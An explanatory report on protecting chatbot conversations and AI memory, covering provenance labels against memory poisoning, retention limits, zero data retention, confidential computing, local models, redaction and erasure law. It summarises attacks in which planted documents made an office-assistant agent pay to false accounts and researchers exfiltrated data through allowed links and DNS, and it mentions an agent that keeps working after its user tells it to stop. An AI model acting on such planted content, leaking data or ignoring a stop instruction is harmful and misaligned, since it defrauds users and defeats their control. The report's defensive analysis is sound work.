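**Recording where each memory came from** lets the system judge a memory by its source, which is more reliable than judging it by its wording. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) tested this on a simulated office assistant that paid invoices and sent reports over 60 sessions. Outside documents contained 150 planted items for each model, such as a false bank account for a supplier. In one version, the model saw a label on each memory showing whether it came from the user or from outside. In another, the software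 around the model also enforced the labels, so an outside memory couldn't trigger a payment unless the user confirmed it. The table shows how often a planted item led to a wrong action.

| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
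| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Four of the models largely respected the labels without enforcement, but a company can't assume that its next model will. The labels also made it easier to clean up after an attack. When Motwani told the system to remove everything that came from the malicious documents, no planted items remained. Without labels, at least two thirds of the saved items remained, because the agent's notes didn't record their source.

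These results are promising but come from favourable conditions. The planted texts were simple and didn't adapt to the defence, and a program simulated the user. The labels can also fail if the agent combines several notes into one and loses track of their sources. Ranking memories by how far the system trusts their source can push out outside evidence that an answer needs, a separate problem that *Utility Under Attack* (2026) examines.

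**Asking the user** adds interruptions even when nobody is attacking. With enforced labels, Motwani's assistant correctly completed 86% of requests without involving the user for every model, down from between 89% and 100%. The user had to confirm or supply each outside fact once, and the system then remembered it as the user's own. The protection also depends on the user spotting false details. When the simulated user approved half of them, the attack on Llama succeeded 15% of the time.

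Motwani's system asks the user before acting on a memory. Asking before saving one would stop false notes earlier, but it would probably interrupt people more often, since ChatGPT saved most of the memories in the donated histories without being asked. Users would also find it harder to judge a note that looks like a harmless preference than to judge a specific bank account just before a payment.

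**Separating stores** blocks some attacks completely. Giving each user a separate memory stops MEXTRA, and keeping the user's own statements apart from outside notes prevents a planted value from replacing a true one. But attackers can still use routes that a barrier doesn't cover. Tenable's researchers got an instruction past OpenAI's separate browsing model through that model's answer, and Radware's researchers got past the barrier between memory and connectors by using the two in the opposite order. *PerMIT* (2026) argues that defences which check one exchange at a time aren't enough, because an attack can enter in one session and act in another.

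A system can also keep real personal details out of the provider's memory. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that replaces details such as an email address with labelled placeholders on the user's device, then restores them in the reply. This reduced the usefulness of the tested memory systems by no more than 1.6%. Someone who copied the provider's memory would get placeholders for the details the software had caught, but malware on the user's device might find the list of real values stored there.

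**Limiting outbound actions** can stop a theft even after an attacker has planted a false memory, but the limit has to cover every way out. OpenAI's check on links didn't stop Tenable or Radware from spelling out data through links that it allowed, and its block on ordinary connections didn't cover DNS lookups. An agent allowed to send email can also reveal private details that way, as it did in *FORGETMENOT*'s email test. Showing the user the exact message and recipient before sending would expose such a leak if the user reads the message.

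## Which protections reduce the risk, and what do they cost?

A provider that kept no conversations would have little for thieves, litigants or advertisers to take, but the legitimate uses of stored conversations would end too.

### The case for keeping logs

Some abuse is visible only across many conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the example of a thief using a company's stolen credentials, who looks like an ordinary customer until someone compares the traffic with that company's normal behaviour. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds the case of an AI agent that keeps working after its user has told it to stop, which a check on any single exchange could miss.

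Logs also help people find out what happened after someone is hurt, as in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, where the attacker's chats are evidence against OpenAI. If a chatbot gave the nurse the wrong deadline for her appeal, she would need the chat to prove it.

Engineers use logs to reproduce faults, since a bug that appears only in the fortieth message of a chat is hard to fix without that chat. Researchers also need real conversations, and without WildChat and the donated histories they would know much less about what people disclose.

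The law requires some organisations to keep records. US securities rules require brokers to keep business communications for at least three years, which can include a client letter that a chatbot drafted. The EU's AI Act requires the automatic logs of high-risk AI systems to be kept for at least six months, but neither rule requires a provider to keep everyone's chats.

These are good reasons to keep some logs for some time, but they don't justify the longest retention periods. Anthropic chose 30 days as its standard period for finding patterns across accounts, so the need to find those patterns can't explain keeping a training copy for five years. Investigators and engineers usually need particular conversations, which a provider could set aside while deleting the rest. The drawback is that people sometimes discover harm only after the provider has deleted a conversation that nobody thought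 important.

### Keeping less

If a service receives about the same number of conversations every day, the number in storage settles at:

stored conversations = conversations per day × days kept

A service that receives a million conversations a day would store 30 million under a 30-day limit and about 1.8 billion, or 61 times as many, under a five-year limit (1,826 days). The ratio is smaller for a fast-growing service, because it received fewer conversations in its early years.

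An intruder who stays in the system can also copy new conversations as they arrive:

conversations exposed = conversations per day × (days kept + days the intruder stays)

An intruder who stays for 18 days, about as long as the one at Phala, could copy 1,844 days' worth of conversations if the provider stores them for five years, 48 days' worth if it stores them for 30 days, and 18 days' worth if it doesn't store them. Cutting retention from five years to 30 days removes about 97% of the exposure. Going from 30 days to no storage removes a little over 60% of what remains, but the provider also loses the ability to compare conversations over time.

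If a provider deletes conversations sooner, police and litigants can get less from it, unless a court orders it to stop deleting them.

**Temporary chats** don't appear in the user's history, so a thief who later gets into the account can't read them there. They protect less against a court order or a break-in at the provider, because the provider still keeps the chats for days or weeks.

**Zero data retention** goes further, but only approved business customers can get it. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that it has never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans, so the nurse can't use it for her own account.

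Zero data retention has exceptions. Under this setting, OpenAI leaves prompts and replies out of its abuse monitoring logs and ignores any request from the customer's software to save a response. But if a developer uses features that hold files or whole conversations, OpenAI may still store them. Data sent to outside tools falls under those tools' own rules. OpenAI also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse, because US law requires it to report them.

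OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, with written notice. It then keeps the content encrypted, and its staff can review it only if the law requires it. OpenAI can instead let staff read flagged content if it considers this necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Anthropic makes exceptions to zero retention to meet legal duties and to combat misuse or harm, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

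Anthropic has partly relaxed the 30-day retention rule it introduced in June 2026. *Covered Models* still lists six models under the rule, including Claude Fable 5.2, added in November. But eligible organisations can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention for their internal applications.

Zero retention kept customers' chats out of the 2025 preservation order, but it didn't stop the intruders in the Dragos study from copying prompts as they arrived. Customers also have to trust the provider to apply zero retention fully, and MiniMax says it did not.

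### Letting the customer hold the logs

Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to detect patterns of abuse without keeping logs their staff can read. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a business can store the logs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of traffic and sends any warning to the customer, so no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026.

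OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, can use storage that the customer controls. OpenAI has also been developing an option in which it stores the content, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff learn the type and severity of a suspected problem but don't see the text. The customer can share the text if it wants to appeal.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer's own staff must deal with the alerts. The customer also pays for the storage. The arrangement should work well when a thief has stolen the customer's key, but it is weaker if the customer is misusing the model, because the customer holds the evidence.

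In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems of such designs. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that works on these designs.

Moving the logs can help or hurt employees. If the nurse's hospital used Anthropic's system, a thief who broke into Anthropic would find fewer of her chats, but the hospital would hold them in its own cloud account, which is worse for her if she is in a dispute with the hospital.

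### Encryption and who holds the key

Chatbots generally use ordinary encryption, which scrambles data on its way to the provider and often in storage too. This stops someone on the same network from reading the text and protects the data on a stolen disk. But the provider holds the keys, so it can still decrypt a conversation for a reviewer or a court, and a software flaw can show the decrypted text to the wrong user.

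Some business customers can hold the master key themselves. At OpenAI, one key encrypts the content, and a master key in the customer's own system controls access to it. The customer can therefore lock OpenAI out of stored data, though OpenAI's software still handles readable text while it answers. But OpenAI warns that if changing keys makes a workspace inaccessible, updating the key system won't recover the data. A customer that wants to stop using its own key has to start a new workspace and leave the old data locked.

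Confer, a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the messaging app Signal, lets individual users hold the keys that encrypt their chats. According to heise online's *Confer*, users register with a passkey, a login credential that a fingerprint or PIN can protect. The user's device derives the encryption keys from the passkey and never sends them to Confer, so a thief who copied Confer's stored chats would get only scrambled text.

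The difficulty is that a model has to process the text to answer it. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for large models. Confer therefore also uses *confidential computing*, which means processing data in hardware that the operator of the machine can't inspect. It works roughly like this:

1. The server's processor sets aside a protected area and encrypts its memory, so even the machine's administrator can't read it.
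2. The processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the software in that area and signs it with a key built into the chip. This step is called attestation.
3. The user's device compares the fingerprint with those of approved software versions. If it doesn't match, the device sends nothing.
4. If it matches, the device encrypts the message so that only the protected area can open it. The model answers there, and the reply goes back encrypted.

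Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether it protects privacy. If the approved version saves every prompt to a disk, its fingerprint will still match. Outsiders therefore need to be able to inspect the code. Freedom of the Press Foundation notes that people with the technical knowledge can do this for Confer.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI tasks that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. It has five requirements:

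- **Stateless computation:** the server uses the data only to answer the request and keeps nothing afterwards.
- **Enforceable guarantees:** the technical design enforces the privacy promises, so they don't depend only on company policy.
- **No privileged runtime access:** staff have no special tools for looking inside a running server, even during a fault.
- **Non-targetability:** an attacker can't single out one user without attacking the system much more widely.
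- **Verifiable transparency:** researchers can inspect the software and check that it is what the servers run.

Private Cloud Compute first ran only on Apple's own chips in its own data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an extension to Google's cloud, which uses Intel processors and NVIDIA chips. Apple says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone there, because someone who controls the rest of the machine may be able to work out protected data indirectly. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every machine in the system, and requires proof from at least two independent suppliers for the components that could do the most damage if an attacker took them over. It planned to phase in the protections during a summer preview, so early requests may not have had all of them.

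In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted cryptographic keys from recent Intel and AMD systems, including Intel attestation keys, which could let an attacker pass off an unprotected server as a protected one. The attack requires physical access to the server, which is difficult to get in a guarded data centre but easy for the server's owner. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their protections.

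Operating mistakes are probably a more common danger. An intruder got into Phala, which sells confidential computing, through a server running without its full security settings.

Encrypting the text doesn't hide when a message was sent or how long the reply was, so an attack like *Whisper Leak* could still work. OpenPCC, an open standard that the Cloud Security Alliance describes, adds measures to hide who sent a request, because timing, payments and other technical data can reveal the sender.

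### What unreadable chats cost

Meta brought this kind of protection to a much larger audience on 13 May 2026, when it announced Incognito Chat for its AI assistant on WhatsApp. According to Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026), Meta says nobody else can read these conversations, including Meta itself. It doesn't save them, and the messages disappear by default. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* describes using attestation to show that nobody has altered the code in the protected area.

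Cross-Border Data Forum's *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, a summary of an analysis by the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Peter Swire, describes the consequences of making chats unreadable to the provider. Meta's staff can't moderate the chats because they can't read them, although automatic checks can continue inside the protected area. The design also limits training and long-term memory. A company that can't know what its chatbot said may also be able to avoid liability for it.

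That last consequence worries Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey. Jungco reports in *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* that Woodward thinks people's questions should stay private, but fears that nobody will be accountable if the chatbot misleads them. The fear is reasonable when the only copy disappears. A chatbot that saves a history encrypted with the user's own key avoids part of the problem, because a user who was harmed could still produce the conversation. The history wouldn't help if the user had died without sharing the key, or was the person who caused the harm.

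### Running the model on the user's device

If the nurse ran a model on her own laptop, no AI company would receive her letter. A break-in at the company or a legal demand served on it could not expose the letter, and the company could not show it to human reviewers, use it for advertising or train on it. This protection ends if the local assistant sends her text to a web search or another outside service.

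It does little to stop police from searching the laptop, the hospital from demanding the chats in discovery, or an infostealer from copying them. She would also have to delete old chats and their backups herself.

The main drawback of running a model locally is lower quality. The memory a model takes up depends on how many parameters it has and how precisely the computer stores them. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes, which fits on many laptops, while one with a trillion parameters would take up about 500 gigabytes. Apple has strong commercial reasons to run AI on its own devices, but it still sends complex reasoning to larger models in the cloud. A small local model may be good enough to tidy up the nurse's letter but less reliable on employment law.

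### Removing details before sending

A cheaper option is to remove sensitive details before sending a message to the provider's model. Nezhad and colleagues tested a warning panel for this on ten students. It appeared when a student tried to send a message containing names, addresses or similar identifiers, and offered to replace each one with a label, a fake value or something more general, such as a year instead of a full date of birth. The students became more careful and also removed some details by hand. However, the researchers designed the panel to ignore health and financial details, and it only had to recognise identifiers they had put in the tasks.

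MemPrivacy, a system for AI memory by Chen and colleagues, automatically replaces sensitive details with placeholders. A small model on the user's device finds the details, and each placeholder, such as EMAIL_1, shows the type of detail it replaces. Users can choose how much to hide. The strictest setting hides anything that could identify or seriously harm them, while the lightest hides only passwords, keys and other details that a thief could use immediately.

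The type labels make a large difference. The researchers tested three memory systems on questions about earlier conversations. They compared MemPrivacy with two alternatives, blanking details out and replacing them with numbered labels that don't show a type. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Memory system | Nothing hidden | Details blanked out | Labels without types | Labels with types |
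|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 65.4% | 38.7% | 58.7% | 64.1% |
| Mem0 | 68.6% | 26.8% | 63.9% | 67.9% |
| Memobase | 38.6% | 21.6% | 33.9% | 37.9% |

Blanking out sensitive details lowered test scores by up to 41.9 percentage points, while replacing them with labels that name the type of information lowered scores by at most 1.3 points in the first test and 1.6 in a second. Hiding only passwords and similar secrets lowered scores even less, by at most 0.3 points in the first test and 0.9 in the second. Thieves are known to search stolen prompts for such secrets, so hiding them seems worth the small drop in scores.

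The weak point is detecting the details. The best MemPrivacy model's recall, a score that falls when details are missed, was 87% on the researchers' own test and 95% on the second. These scores give partial credit, so they aren't exact shares of the details found, but some details would clearly have reached the provider. Poor detection also makes the answers less accurate. Mem0's accuracy fell to 32% when GPT-5.2 did the detecting.

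OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which the company also uses before contractors review chats, did much worse on the researchers' test, with an F1 score of 35.5%. The test put the filter at a disadvantage, because the filter covers only eight kinds of information and half of the test conversations were in Chinese. It scored 85.3% on the second test.

MemPrivacy's results also come from favourable conditions. Language models generated the conversations in the main test from the profiles of 40 invented users, and the researchers trained their detector on similar material from another 160. They reported processing times of about two seconds or less per message, but measured them on a data-centre chip, not a phone. They didn't test whether someone could identify a user from the text that remained. Even with every name replaced, a colleague might recognise the nurse's account of her dispute. In Pham and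 colleagues' experiments, rewriting prompts did almost nothing to stop the provider from linking them to a known user.

### Studying conversations without reading them

Providers can learn how people use a chatbot without having staff read individual chats. Anthropic does this with a system called Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio*:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details.
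2. Software groups summaries with similar meanings.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, again without private details.
4. The system drops groups that contain too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.
5. The system arranges the groups by subject so that analysts can browse them.

An analyst might therefore see a group called "Help responding to workplace discipline" but not the nurse's letter. Clio can also reveal coordinated abuse. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, whose individual conversations had looked harmless.

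The minimum group size makes it unlikely, but not impossible, that a description is about one person. If everyone in a group shares a sensitive fact, the description can reveal that fact about anyone known to be in it, however large the group is. An attacker could also create many accounts and submit conversations similar to a target's, so that the group passes the minimum size but contains only one real person. And the models that do the summarising and checking can miss a private detail.

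Clio reduces the number of employees who need to read users' conversations. It doesn't reduce what is in storage, since it needs the original conversations to process them. It also doesn't provide the mathematical limit on one person's influence on the output that differential privacy does.

### Data minimisation and erasure

The protections so far depend mostly on what companies choose to offer. In Europe and California, the law also limits what they may keep.

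The GDPR's principle of data minimisation allows a company to process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. A separate rule bars it from keeping the data in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. Neither rule sets a number of days, so a provider can defend a long retention period if it can explain why it needs one. An open fraud investigation is a stronger reason than the possibility of using the data for training later.

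When someone uses the GDPR's right to erasure, the company normally has a month to respond.

California's main privacy law allows businesses to collect, use and keep personal information only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate. They must tell people how long they keep each category of information, or how they decide. They normally have 45 days to act on a deletion request and must pass it on to their service providers. The law covers only businesses that are above certain sizes or trade in personal data in certain ways, so it may not cover a small app built on another company's model.

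The two deletion rights also differ in scope. The European right covers personal data about someone, whatever its source, while California's covers information that the business collected *from* the person. If a chatbot inferred from the nurse's messages that she was depressed, a provider could argue that California's right doesn't cover that inference.

Data is hardest to erase once a model has trained on it. The UK's privacy regulator warned in draft guidance, quoted by Jarin and colleagues, that erasure "may not be possible without retraining the model" or deleting it. Jarin and colleagues want regulators to apply access and deletion rights to persistent memory as well. Under their proposal, a deleted fact would have to stop appearing in later answers and actions, which outsiders could test by questioning the chatbot.

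Enforcement cases have so far done little to clarify how long a provider may keep chats. The best-known case began in March 2023, when Italy's privacy regulator temporarily blocked ChatGPT. In December 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, mainly over its legal basis for training, poor information for users, missing age checks and failure to notify the regulator of the March 2023 chat-title bug. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

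In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon of keeping children's recordings from its Alexa voice assistant for too long and of failing to delete all the transcripts when parents asked. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and accept a court order on deletion, without admitting to breaking the law. In California, Honda agreed in 2025 to pay $632,500, partly for demanding more information than it needed from people making privacy requests.

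These cases show that regulators can act on excessive collection and failed deletion, but they give a chatbot provider little guidance on whether keeping conversations for 30 days, 18 months or five years is too long.

### Which protection works against which threat

The table applies only if each measure works as designed. None of them reliably stops hostile text from misleading an AI agent that has permission to use private data. Preventing this requires the separate defences for agents and their memory.

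| Protection | Theft from the provider | Legal demand to the provider | Stolen login or infected device | Training and human review | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion after 30 days instead of five years | Large reduction | Large reduction, unless a court stops deletion | Helps if the visible history goes too | Little effect on recent chats | Less evidence of harm found late |
| Temporary chats | Some reduction | Some reduction | Hides past chats from a stolen login | Usually no training; safety review continues | No lasting history |
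| Zero data retention | Protects stored text, not live traffic | Little text to hand over | Doesn't protect the customer's own copies | Stops most of it, with exceptions | Business customers only; abuse is harder to detect |
| Logs and keys held by the customer | Strong for stored text | Moves much of the demand to the customer | Little effect | Limits review by the provider | Alerts to staff; lost keys can mean lost data |
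| Confidential computing with user-held keys | Strong, if the hardware and settings are sound | Little readable text to hand over | No protection on an infected device | Prevents reading by staff | Less moderation and evidence |
| Model on the user's device | Strong | Strong | No protection on an infected device | Strong | Weaker answers; the user manages the data |
| Removing details before sending | Partial | Partial | Partial for a stolen login; none on an infected device | Partial | Missed details and slightly worse answers |
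| Clio-style grouping | None | None | None | Less reading by staff | No mathematical guarantee |
| Legal right to erasure | Partial | Partial | Partial | Doesn't undo past training | The user must ask; exceptions apply |
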